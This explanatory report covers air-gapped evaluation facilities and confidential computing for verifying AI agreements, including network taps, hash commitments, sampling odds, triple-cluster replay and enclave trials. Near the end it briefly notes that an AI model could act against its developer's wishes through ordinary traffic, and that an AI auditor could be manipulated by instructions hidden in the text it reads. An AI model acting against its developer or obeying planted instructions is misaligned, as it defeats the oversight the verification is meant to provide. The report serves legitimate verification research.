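# Air-gapped facilities for protecting data in the verification of AI agreements

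## Why verification data needs protecting and what an air gap is

An air-gapped facility is a room or building whose computers have no uncontrolled connection to the outside world. Researchers who study how states could verify agreements on artificial intelligence want such facilities to be used for examining an AI developer's secret data without letting anyone take a copy.

An agreement might allow a company to serve only models on an approved list, and an inspector might want to check whether a particular answer sent to a user came from one of them. The direct way to check is replay, which means running the approved model on the user's text again under the same settings and seeing whether the same answer comes out. This requires the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model) and the user's text. The weights may well be the most valuable thing the company has,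 and the text is private.

The literature calls the inspected party the prover and the inspecting party the verifier, which may be a rival state, a regulator or an international body. The prover fears that the verifier will use the check to steal weights, code or training data. The verifier fears that the prover will tamper with the equipment, software or records so that a violation passes as compliance. Reducing one fear can worsen the other. If the verifier brings its own computers, the prover has to give them access to secrets they might copy. If the prover supplies the computers instead, the verifier has to rely on results that might be rigged.

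Changing the rule does not remove the problem, because most rules on AI require the same task, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Someone must establish what models, data and code the prover used so that tests can be run on them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all its domestic companies. He also asks that the verification system leave the inspected site no less secure than before.

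For states these roles are still largely hypothetical. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 commits developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). It requires no verification facility, and neither the United States nor China is listed as a signatory. The Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027, is only a proposal. Under it, independent experts would check that developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported plans for a US-China channel on AI incidents and a further dialogue, which fall far short of inspection. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, judge that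 the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

### From traffic to verdict

A large AI cluster produces too much output for anyone to replay all of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips outputs 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. The proposals therefore use simple equipment to record everything as it happens, and more elaborate equipment to examine a small random part of the record later.

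Commitments tie the two halves together. A hash function turns any file, however long, into a short string, often of 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can practically find a second file that gives it too. Nor can anyone run the function backwards from the string to the file. A prover who hands over the hash of a record has therefore fixed what the record says without showing it. In Cankaya's working paper the whole chain runs like this:

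1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, sits on the links between the prover's AI servers and the outside. It hashes what passes and sends out only the hashes.
2. Both parties receive the hashes and store them. The prover also computes them afresh from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest, a list of claims about what each stretch of hashes contains (this one a chat answer, that one a file download).
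4. At any later time the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce what lies behind them.
5. The prover feeds the matching plaintext into an evaluation facility, a small set of isolated computers that both sides accept. These hash the plaintext again, compare the result with the stored hash, replay the declared computation and screen it against the rules.
6. A verdict leaves the facility. If all is well, it need contain no more than the hashes that the verifier asked about.

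The verifier's staff never see the plaintext. The prover can't tamper with records undetected, because it commits to their hashes before it learns which records it will have to produce, and a record that it edits afterwards no longer matches its hash.

What happens after a failed challenge depends on how it failed. If the plaintext is missing or does not match its hash, the prover has failed outright. If the replay gives a different answer from the recorded one, the prover may have lied about the workload or its settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate. If the computers in the facility give different answers from one another, nothing leaves the facility and the parties investigate why.

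Storing records also lets the verifier write better screening software later and run it on old traffic, so anyone cheating has to guess what future software will look for.

A tap monitors only the data centre it is attached to, and the scheme of Baker and colleagues treats finding hidden data centres as a separate task. Step 5 needs small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, which Baker and colleagues list among the things that still have to be built.

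### The Secure Gateway Device

Capturing traffic with a plain tap would fail both parties. The prover could hide messages in parts of the traffic that no later check covers, and the verifier could supply a tap that secretly sends out more than hashes. Cankaya et al. designed their Secure Gateway Device to guard against both, and it is the most complete design so far for capture.

The device sits where the data centre meets the outside network, just inside the point at which the facility removes transport encryption, so that readable traffic passes through it. If internal links have their own encryption, the device hashes the encrypted text and the prover stores the keys for later. Every packet has a header with addresses and housekeeping numbers, some of which the sender can choose freely and so use as a hidden channel. For example, a customer's computer that uses port 5000 to mean 0 and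 port 5001 to mean 1 sends one bit with every connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second. The device overwrites such fields with random numbers and keeps tables so that replies still reach the right computer. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can also encode a message.

Whoever generates the random numbers could hide a message in them. The design addresses this with a coin-flip protocol. The prover and the verifier each have a machine that commits to a number. Both machines then reveal their numbers, and the device uses a combination of the two that neither side could have controlled.

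No processor in the design needs to be trusted by both sides. The hashes leave on their own optical fibre, and a passive splitter on it gives the prover an identical copy, so the prover can confirm that only hashes go out. The prover also re-times the stream in case the verifier's hardware encodes information in its timing, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that nothing else has changed.

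The amount of traffic in each hash matters because a hash hides its contents only if they are hard to guess. Chat services often stream their answers one token at a time. With a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens and one hash per token, a verifier could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and use them to identify each token in the answer, unless the packet also held something unpredictable, such as a timestamp. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could work through the plausible sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending ten tokens at a time or hashing a hundred packets together.

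Larger groups create more work for the prover, which must reproduce the whole group when the verifier challenges it. Suppose one hash covers 150 packets, and two answers take up 120 and 70 packets. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second, so a challenge to that hash requires the prover to bring both prompts into the facility. In the extreme case of one hash a month, a single challenge would require a month of recomputation.

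Storing the data is relatively cheap. Even on deliberately wasteful assumptions, the prover with 100,000 chips would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of plaintext a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size.

The device is still a design. It has been simulated in Python at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, although other researchers have built equipment that scrubs headers at that speed. A more serious gap is in the AI models' answers. As long as replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, a prover can hide roughly 0.1 bits in each token, by the estimate the paper uses. For a fully busy cluster of 200,000 chips, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three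 days. Bit-exact replay would reduce this leakage towards zero, so the capture stage depends on how good the evaluation stage is.

### Why a few hundred checks can be enough

Defenses against a rival state's best hackers don't have to be perfect if that state will cheat only when it has a good enough chance of getting away with it. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, describes this kind of opponent, and Cankaya builds on it. A state that cheats inside an agreement wants to stay in it, so it has reason to avoid detection. If it didn't mind exposure, it could just cut the cables, and the verifier would notice when the hashes stopped arriving.

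In his summary, deterrence holds when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the expected gain from cheating. The need to stay covert reverses the usual odds in computer security, where an attacker can fail repeatedly and try again. A covert attacker is finished after one failure, so the defender can stack several imperfect safeguards and needs only one of them to work once.

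Random sampling is the cheapest of these safeguards. If a fraction p of the prover's records is false, one random check hits an honest record with probability 1 − p. The chance that n checks all hit honest records is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300, the probability of missing every false record is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the verifier catches the prover with a probability of about 95%. If 0.1% are false, the same confidence requires 3,000 checks. In general, 95% confidence requires about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of records that are false.

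| Checks | Chance of detecting a 1% rate of false records | Chance of detecting a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a data centre ten times as large needs no more checks for the same percentage. An evaluation facility can therefore be small.

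Even the low detection chances in the table may deter cheating. If a prover cheats at a 0.1% rate and the verifier makes 300 checks, the verifier has about a one in four chance of catching it. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile once the harm to the prover from exposure would be about four times what it hoped to gain. Checks also add up, so a prover that keeps cheating at that rate through ten such rounds faces 3,000 of them.

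But in the cluster of 100,000 chips, even 0.1% of the output is about 17 billion tokens a day, and sampling would almost certainly miss one false record among billions. Sampling therefore works much better for a rule against running an unapproved service for months than for a rule against asking a model one particular question. Cankaya leaves open how much evasion would defeat an agreement.

The formula also assumes that every check recognises a false record. A prover can try to defeat the checks by privately building a replica of the verification system and practising on it until some trick works reliably. It can also blame a mismatch on a malfunction, because a failed comparison does not show whether cheating or a stray cosmic ray caused it. If that excuse is always available, the expected penalty for being caught falls. Cankaya proposes testing beforehand to learn what ordinary faults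 look like, and agreeing on a procedure for attributing each anomaly to error or malice.

The covert-adversary argument works well against a prover who must cheat repeatedly to gain anything. It works less well against theft, because a verifier that gets the weights out once has them for good, even if the prover finds out the next day. Protection against theft therefore has to be much closer to perfect than protection against tampering, which is the main reason to put an air gap around the place where the plaintext goes.

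### What counts as an air gap

Strictly, an air-gapped computer has no network interface, wired or wireless, to the outside, so data enters or leaves only when a person carries it. The term has a looser meaning in verification designs, because the verifier has to send questions in and get a verdict out.

Some uses of the term "air-gapped" are much looser than others. Cankaya and colleagues describe a whole AI cluster as air-gapped "apart from links eventually passing through" their gateway device, and those links carry customers' traffic in both directions all day. The evaluation facility in the working paper allows much less communication. The verifier's challenges come in through a data diode, a link that lets signals pass one way only. It can be as simple as a laser at the sending end and a light sensor at the receiving end, with nothing at the receiving end that could shine back, and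 the prover can attach splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way. The verdict goes out on a fibre where both parties can see the same bits. In both cases, no uncontrolled connection remains.

The two air gaps guard against different people, though. The gap around the prover's servers is meant to stop the prover from communicating unobserved with its own machines. A very slow leak may be tolerable there, since the results of most large computations are far too big to send through it. The gap around the evaluation facility is meant to keep secrets from the verifier, whose own programmable devices work inside it on weights and customer data. Cankaya thinks that even a leak of fewer than ten bits can matter there. Radio emissions, sound and power lines can carry signals across both gaps.

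A cloud operator can isolate machines through software settings, by putting them on a private network and blocking outgoing traffic with a firewall rule, but the cable and the equipment that would carry the traffic are still there. One wrong rule or stolen administrator password can reconnect the machines without any visible change in the room. Physical isolation can also fail, but someone has to bring in a cable, a transmitter or an accomplice, which guards or cameras may detect.

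When two parties distrust each other, being able to inspect a barrier probably matters more than its strength on paper. Cankaya lists things that stay untrusted even after inspection, including any information-processing chip that the relying party did not make domestically and any software that it neither wrote nor can formally verify. A firewall supplied by the other side consists of such chips and software. Attestation, a chip's signed statement about the software it has loaded, does not solve this, because trusting the signature requires trusting the chip's maker. A fibre splitter, by contrast, is "Glass touching glass", in Cankaya's words, and either side can examine one under a microscope.

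## The case for an air-gapped evaluation facility

One-way links and fibres that both sides can inspect control what data enters and leaves a room, but somebody still has to own the computers inside, and neither party can simply accept the other's. Baker and colleagues address this by dividing control of the site.

One proposal is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers away from the prover's own data centre. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers. The prover, or someone the prover trusts, runs the "outer room", meaning the space around the cluster, the wires that enter it and the door.

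Each party can then guard against the risk it fears. The verifier fears rigged results, but to rig them the prover would have to tamper with machines that the verifier's own staff bought, installed and now watch. The prover fears theft, but it doesn't need to know what those machines do with its weights as long as it controls every way data could leave. It can block wired connections and perhaps build a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops radio waves. Its guards supervise the verifier's operators, check what appears on their screens and search the operators for storage devices when they leave. The prover also limits how much information the operators may take out. If it knows which tests the verifier will run, it can work out some of the expected results itself, which leaves less room to hide stolen data in the permitted output.

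Baker and colleagues expect the verifier to find its own hardware much easier to secure than hardware the prover runs. The verifier can buy from suppliers it trusts, run the same calculation on machines from several makers, and protect the machines against attempts to trigger a hidden flaw. It could also afford to replace a faulty chip in a small cluster, whereas replacing four million of the prover's AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

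The operators are a weak point because guards can search them for memory sticks but can't check what they remember. An engineer couldn't memorise a terabyte of weights, but could well remember how a model is built, or a training trick that took the prover a year to find. Fixed software avoids this risk because nobody has to look at the data, but its developers must foresee every test. Human auditors can follow up odd results, and the parties could limit what they see or even keep volunteers physically isolated. Baker and colleagues also consider AI agents as auditors. An agent could follow up odd results too, and the parties could wipe its memory afterwards, though it is unclear when agents will be reliable enough.

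Someone could also bribe the guards. Baker and colleagues reply that a prover already accepts this risk in its own data centres. That is true, but no rival's machine reads the plaintext there, so a bribed guard still has to help someone find and copy the weights. At a trusted cluster, the verifier's equipment already holds the weights, so a guard might only have to look away.

The prover can count the bits that leave, but it can't always tell whether they are the right bits, because it has no computer of its own in the room doing the same work. Cankaya's auditing environment adds such a computer.

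### Three clusters that have to agree

Cankaya's design, published in June 2026, is his provisional first choice, and he would replace it with cryptographic proofs if those became practical. Because the taps are kept simple, computers in the evaluation facility have to reassemble files, run large models and execute screening programs, which gives an attacker more to target there. He accepts this because the facility handles only a small sample and has no customers waiting for answers. It might fill just three server racks, which the parties can guard far more strictly than a whole data centre.

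The racks hold at least three small clusters that all do the same job. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one. The clusters come from different supply chains and share as little hardware and software as possible.

The verifier's challenge enters through the one-way data diode, and the prover then supplies the plaintext. Both inputs pass through optical splitters that send an identical copy to every cluster. Without the splitters, the prover could give genuine records to one cluster and edited records to another, and nobody could tell afterwards whether the clusters disagreed because of the machines or because they had received different records.

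Each of the three clusters replays the computation, screens it and produces a verdict. The facility releases nothing unless all the verdicts are identical. A prover that wants a false pass can easily rig its own cluster, but it must also make the other two give the same wrong answer. A verifier that wants to hide stolen data in the verdict has the same difficulty, because the altered verdict would not match the one from the prover's cluster.

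Suppose, for illustration, that a party has a 10% chance of secretly subverting any one cluster it doesn't control. If its attempts on two clusters are independent, it has a 1% chance of subverting both. If the clusters share a flawed chip or piece of code, one attack may work on both, and the chance rises back towards 10%. The separate supply chains therefore matter at least as much as the number of clusters.

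Requiring unanimity lets any party block a verdict by making its own cluster misbehave. The verifier can also use blocked verdicts to extract information, because if its device deliberately fails on only some records, each failure reveals one bit about the record. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a tolerable rate of such faults and to investigate any device that exceeds it.

The comparison also reveals the tests to the prover, because all the clusters must run the same screening software. Cankaya suggests that each cluster check for both parties' signatures on a program before running it. Baker and colleagues point out that openness lets both sides vet a test but also helps a prover find ways to fool it, so they suggest keeping some mechanisms confidential. It is hard to see how a test could stay confidential if the prover's cluster has to reproduce the result. The verifier can still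 surprise the prover, mainly by running new tests on old records.

### A fast machine that nobody has to trust

Replaying a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to check thoroughly. Cankaya therefore divides the work within each cluster between two kinds of machine. The instructor is a small, simple device that its owner can plausibly secure. The executor is an ordinary, fast AI server that even its owner doesn't have to trust.

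The instructor sends the executor the claimed inputs of a computation, but not the claimed result. The executor runs the computation and returns its result, which the instructor compares with the claimed one. The trusted computing base (the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold) can stay small because the instructor only has to handle files and compare bits.

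Withholding the result matters because the verifier may want to replay the work on the same kind of chip that the prover used, and that chip might be sabotaged. A sabotaged executor that had the expected answer could return it without doing the work. The prover chooses some of the inputs, though, so in principle it could hide the answer in them for a sabotaged executor to extract. The other clusters make this harder if their executors come from different manufacturers.

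### Getting the verdict out

Two verdicts can match in every bit and still differ as physical signals. The verifier's laser might transmit a hidden message by shifting its wavelength slightly or sending some pulses a little late, which wouldn't show up when the bits are compared. The prover's gateway blocks such messages by converting the light into an electrical signal and generating new light from it. The gateway also re-times the bits, as the prover does with the hashes from the taps.

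The prover's equipment handles the verdict last and could change it. Another splitter therefore sends a copy of the fresh signal back to the verifier's machine, which compares the copy with the verdict it sent. Both parties receive the final output, so each knows exactly what the other has learned.

If that last comparison fails, the verifier's machine must raise an alarm from a sealed room whose exit the prover operates. Cankaya identifies the same problem for the network taps but leaves it unsolved. A missing verdict would work as a crude alarm, but the verifier couldn't tell whether the cause was a dishonest gateway or a broken cable.

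### One honest answer and several lies

Suppose an agreement lets a company serve only Model A, whose weights the company committed to when the model was approved. A user asks for a summary of a contract, and Model A writes one. The tap hashes the request and the answer along with the surrounding traffic. Three weeks later the verifier happens to pick those hashes, and the check goes as follows:

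1. The company supplies the traffic, the entry in its manifest (an answer from Model A) and the technical details needed for a replay. These include the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests that the server was processing together.
2. Every cluster hashes the traffic and finds that it matches. It then reassembles the packets into a request and an answer, and checks that they fit the manifest.
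3. Each instructor gives its executor the contract, the question and Model A's weights, and compares the new summary with the recorded one.
4. The screening software checks that the model is on the approved list and that the request wasn't for a forbidden purpose.
5. The clusters compare verdicts. They agree, and the facility releases the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The verifier already had those hashes, so it learns only that the record passed. The prover could have written down the entire honest output in advance, and any extra bit would be noticeable.

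Now suppose the company secretly used an unapproved model, Model B, and declared Model A. If it handed over the real traffic, the hashes would match, but Model A would not reproduce Model B's summary. The company could say that it had recorded the settings wrongly or that a server had malfunctioned, and the parties would have to investigate. The verifier could then challenge more records from the same period. An occasional malfunction should cause mismatches in only a few of them, while a different model would cause mismatches in almost all.

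Alternatively, the company could run Model A after receiving the challenge and submit the new summary as if it were the original. This time the replay would succeed, but the new text would not match the old hash, so the company would fail outright. An honest company that loses a disk also fails any challenge to the records on it, so compliance requires reliable backups.

The company might instead rig its own cluster to approve the false record. The verifier's and third party's clusters would reject it, so no verdict would leave the facility. Since the other two clusters agreed, investigators would probably examine the company's machines first.

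A rational cheater would choose the lie that is easiest to explain away, which is one that appears as a mismatch when the computation is replayed. Honest computations sometimes fail to match too, but more exact replay makes this rarer and the excuse less plausible.

None of these checks would catch a company that used Model A to run a fraud campaign, because the traffic would be genuine, the manifest would list the right model, and the replay would succeed. Cankaya considers this kind of violation, an approved model put to a forbidden use, the hardest to defend against. Only the screening software can detect it, and to do so it has to classify conversations by their purpose.

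He suggests using AI agents for the job and cites some early work. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It uses measurements such as power draw and memory use to distinguish training a model from running it, which is much easier than judging intent. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns in how customers use Claude and can spot coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately doesn't let it trigger automatic enforcement. A protocol called Agentic Witnessing limits an AI auditor to four possible answers (true, false, unsure or error), so each answer carries at most two bits. But the auditor still has to read text from the prover, who could include instructions meant to manipulate it.

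False alarms may be a bigger problem than manipulation. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of innocent records, and the verifier checks 300 records a day. An honest prover then gets about 90 flags a month. If 1% of the prover's traffic is forbidden and the software catches all of it, the total roughly doubles. The verifier would notice, because an honest prover's monthly total typically varies by only about 10. If 0.1% is forbidden, the total is about 99, which an honest prover could easily reach by chance.

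A patient cheater can stay within that margin while false alarms lead the verifier to ignore flags. The verifier could examine every flagged record more closely, but most would be false alarms, and examining them might expose the private conversations that the facility was meant to protect. So the covert-adversary argument, which holds that a single detection is enough to deter cheating, works well for false hashes but less well for judgements about meaning.

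### What isolation removes

An attacker can probe a networked computer from another continent, see how it responds and try again. Isolation prevents this kind of attack. An outsider might still get something harmful into the facility by disguising it as a challenge or a screening program, but would see no response except an eventual verdict. Isolation also makes sabotage by broadcast harder because, as Baker and colleagues note, a verifier can't easily send a message to many devices at once if they are off the internet.

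Anyone who wants more than that needs physical access, whether in person, through a bribed insider or through equipment altered before delivery. All three take preparation and risk exposure, which a covert adversary has to avoid. Cankaya adds that a prover has to make the verifier's machines produce convincing false verdicts, and gains nothing by just switching them off.

The most important effect of an air gap is to limit theft, even if the verifier's cluster is completely malicious and holds a full copy of the weights. If nobody carries anything out and no side channel (an unintended path such as radio emission or sound) is open, the cluster can leak only what fits into the permitted output. Very little fits, because the prover can predict nearly all of an honest verdict. This protection doesn't depend on the verifier's software being honest or free of bugs.

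The air gap protects the prover much more than the verifier. It keeps secrets inside the facility but doesn't ensure that results are correct. For that, the verifier has to rely on its own hardware, its guards and the comparison between clusters. Isolation makes some of this harder, because the verifier's engineers can't watch their machines remotely or collect detailed error logs. They may also be unable to remove a suspicious machine for examination, because its disks might contain model weights.

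The prover also still faces several dangers. According to Cankaya, a malicious verifier could extract secrets through the monitored fibre, side channels, or inspectors and guards it has compromised. He suggests countering compromised inspectors and guards by using teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Each additional facility adds places where a leak could occur, so a prover with many data centres has to choose between guarding many small facilities and sending its secrets to a few shared ones.

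The threat model also omits the AI model itself, because both of its adversaries are groups of people. A model could act against its developer's wishes through ordinary, permitted traffic. The hashes would match and the replay would succeed, because the model did produce that output. Screening might catch this, but the threat of exposure might not deter a model that has no stake in the agreement.

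### What exists so far

No one has built the complete facility. Cankaya presents his design as a working draft and invites specialists to find mistakes in it. He expects that engineers could build most of it from ordinary commercial parts, though the instructor may need custom-configured chips.

Parts of the idea are older. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft use redundant computers that compare results before acting, though mainly to catch faults rather than attackers. N-Variant Systems, a security technique that Cankaya cites, runs several different versions of a program and withholds the output until they agree, so an attacker needs one input that defeats every version. SAFER PATH applies a similar principle to processors that may contain hidden sabotage. It is intended for physically different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip and so did not test the benefit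 of using different processors.

The closest precedent for the instructor is TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and lets output through only if the results match. The sentry's logic takes 3,543 lines of hardware code, which is short enough to make a mathematical proof of correctness realistic. But TrustGuard relies on a single sentry that everybody trusts, which two rival states don't have.

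The most relevant project for AI workloads is a pilot by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm. The firm's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a replay system that combines network taps with a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses a method called DiFR, which checks whether a recorded answer is statistically consistent with the declared model, so it tolerates small numerical differences between runs. The firm is also working on packet hashing, tap design and power-use analysis.

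Another of its projects is a method for erasing memory. The operator fills a machine's memory with random data that can't be compressed, and the verifier then asks for random pieces of it to check that the memory holds nothing else. The main purpose is to check that a prover's servers have no room for an undeclared workload, but the parties could also use the method on evaluation machines that have held weights. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that the process would take about 24 hours on a system built on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly because disks are slow to write to, and about 43 minutes without the disks. An evaluation machine that kept secrets only in working memory would therefore be much quicker to clear.

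Security for AI verification is less advanced than the algorithms. Amodo's assessment of the field, summarised in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, found significant progress on the algorithms but much less on turning them into deployed systems. It graded several areas as not on track: the security of replay servers, the reporting of results, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits. Attack tests on replay systems had not started.

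Lucid, a startup, wants to close part of this gap within 18 months. It is setting up a testbed at a government-funded research institute, starting with two servers that hold eight H100 chips each and run the institute's real workloads. The institute will attack the system Lucid builds, following a test plan that it doesn't show Lucid beforehand. The planned attacks include physical tampering, falsified power readings, side channels and hidden network routes. Both have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

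Unlike an evaluation facility, the first version of the testbed relies on security features inside the chips to report which model is loaded, and it sits beside a working cluster instead of replaying plaintext in a sealed room. It may reveal a lot about tampering with installed equipment, but it won't show whether three mutually hostile clusters can share a room. Lucid Computing does intend to develop replay prototypes for its partners to attack. It acknowledges that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is unsolved and that the testbed is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

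Some basic parts of the design are still missing. Cankaya does not yet know how the parties could install their machines in the shared facility without giving one another a chance to tamper, or how to supply the electricity securely. The design also does not yet specify what device would turn the prover's files into light so that the first splitter can copy them to the three clusters, or who would supply that device.

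## The case for confidential computing

Confidential computing would avoid the shared room by isolating the data inside the processor. The chip keeps data encrypted everywhere outside a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, and signs a statement of what software it has loaded. The main buyers of confidential computing are cloud customers who want to rent a computer without letting its owner read their data. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a split between three roles, in which the cloud company runs the chip, the processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data.

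An auditor and an AI developer have a similar problem, since each wants to use a computer that the other might control.

### From the factory key to the decrypted weights

The chain of trust starts at the factory, where the manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from this number, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

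When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, so the firmware hashes the operating system, which hashes the application. The hashes accumulate in a record that later software can extend but not rewrite. Someone can still load malicious software during this measured start-up, but the record will then differ from that of a machine running the expected software.

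The chip also creates a new memory key each time it starts and uses it to encrypt whatever the enclave writes to main memory. An operator who takes over the host's operating system or reads a memory module directly should find only ciphertext. AI models mostly run on separate graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover GPUs too. Nvidia's H100 and later chips have their own identity keys and attestation, and encrypt the link to the main processor.

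In the next step, attestation, the remote party sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing this number, the hashes and the chip's firmware version. The random number shows that the report is new. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just generated. The private key never leaves protected memory, so only that software on that chip can decrypt data encrypted to the public key.

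The remote party releases the key that decrypts its data only after checking the signature and the hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to automate this step with a key-management service, which withholds the key unless the attestation matches a policy set in advance.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows what software produces it. The usual solution is a reproducible build, where anyone who compiles the published source code gets a file with the same hash. But the chip's lowest layers of firmware are closed-source, so the parties have to trust the manufacturer for those.

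### One audit where only the score comes out

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model refuses dangerous requests. An auditor has 500 secret test prompts, which would lose their value if the developer could train on them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure for this situation:

1. Either party rents a protected machine. Renting it confers one special power, which is to switch the machine off.
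2. Both parties request an attestation and check for themselves that the machine has loaded the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends its encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor sends its encrypted prompts and the code that marks the answers. Each can first share a fake version of its material so that the other can write compatible code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may black out lines that contain trade secrets if the enclave confirms that those lines call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
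5. Once both parties approve, the machine runs the test and releases the score.
6. The machine shuts down, which destroys its memory keys.

The score itself can leak a little information about the weights. A pass rate on 500 prompts can take 501 values, so an auditor with dishonest marking code could learn up to about nine bits from each run. That is far too little to steal a terabyte of weights, but it is enough to answer a few yes-or-no questions about how the model is built. The developer therefore has good reason to take the code review seriously.

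The procedure shows how a model performs on a test, but an agreement may also need to establish that customers get the model the auditor tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to show this. After the test, the enclave publishes a signed record that ties the hashes of the model and the test to the score. A second enclave then serves customers and loads a model only if its hash matches the record. Each answer comes with a signature that ties it to the model, the prompt and the audit score. If the signatures are sound, this does much of what the taps and replays do in Cankaya's design, and it covers every answer instead of a sample.

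### What the commercial market offers

Anyone can rent a confidential machine from Google, Microsoft or Tencent, whereas no one has built Cankaya's facility. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay written during a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, Gloria Z (2026) makes a sympathetic case for enclaves that centres on this availability. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have published designs for private AI services that use confidential machines.

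In these services, the customer's app checks the server's attestation before it sends a message. A treaty inspector would do nearly the same check and could do it from another continent. Because software does the checking, adding a hundred data centres would take little extra labour and no new buildings. The companies also have a commercial reason to fix many of the remaining problems, whereas few customers would pay for a room with three computer clusters for parties that distrust each other.

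Gloria Z also argues that enclaves could make monitoring less intrusive. An agreement could require the software that runs a model to pass every request through a safety filter and to log how much computing it used. The inspector would check that this software was running, and nobody would have to read the conversations. Random sampling would almost certainly miss a single forbidden request, while the filter would examine it. The filter would still make mistakes, so false alarms would remain a problem.

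### What the trials measured

The first trial between two organisations took place in 2024. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners ran the test on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, using GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time writing, reviewing and approving the computation. Two rival states would surely take longer, since these partners wanted the trial to succeed and had no secrets at stake.

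Schnabl and colleagues measured the drawbacks of using an enclave without a GPU. They ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
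|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The paper puts the cost of inference in the enclave at 2.2 times that on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that on a GPU. The first figure matches the prices, but the second is actually the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of about five times on GPUs that support confidential computing.

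Newer measurements show much better performance. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 chips. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its speed, and training lost 10–13%. Unmodified software could lose 30–40%, mainly because every command to the GPU has to cross an encrypted channel and some programs send far more commands than they need to. The arithmetic ran at full speed. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the system was secure. They also tested only one server, so the slowdown from encrypting traffic among many servers is still unknown.

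In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first such trial in which both sides had secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. This test used a single H100 in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

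Trask and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the auditors could not inspect all of the model's code, because removing Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. They also acknowledge that outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google therefore supplied the model, the cloud and the check on the cloud. That may be good enough for a company and an evaluator who cooperate, but a verifier that thought Google might cheat would have little reason to accept the result.

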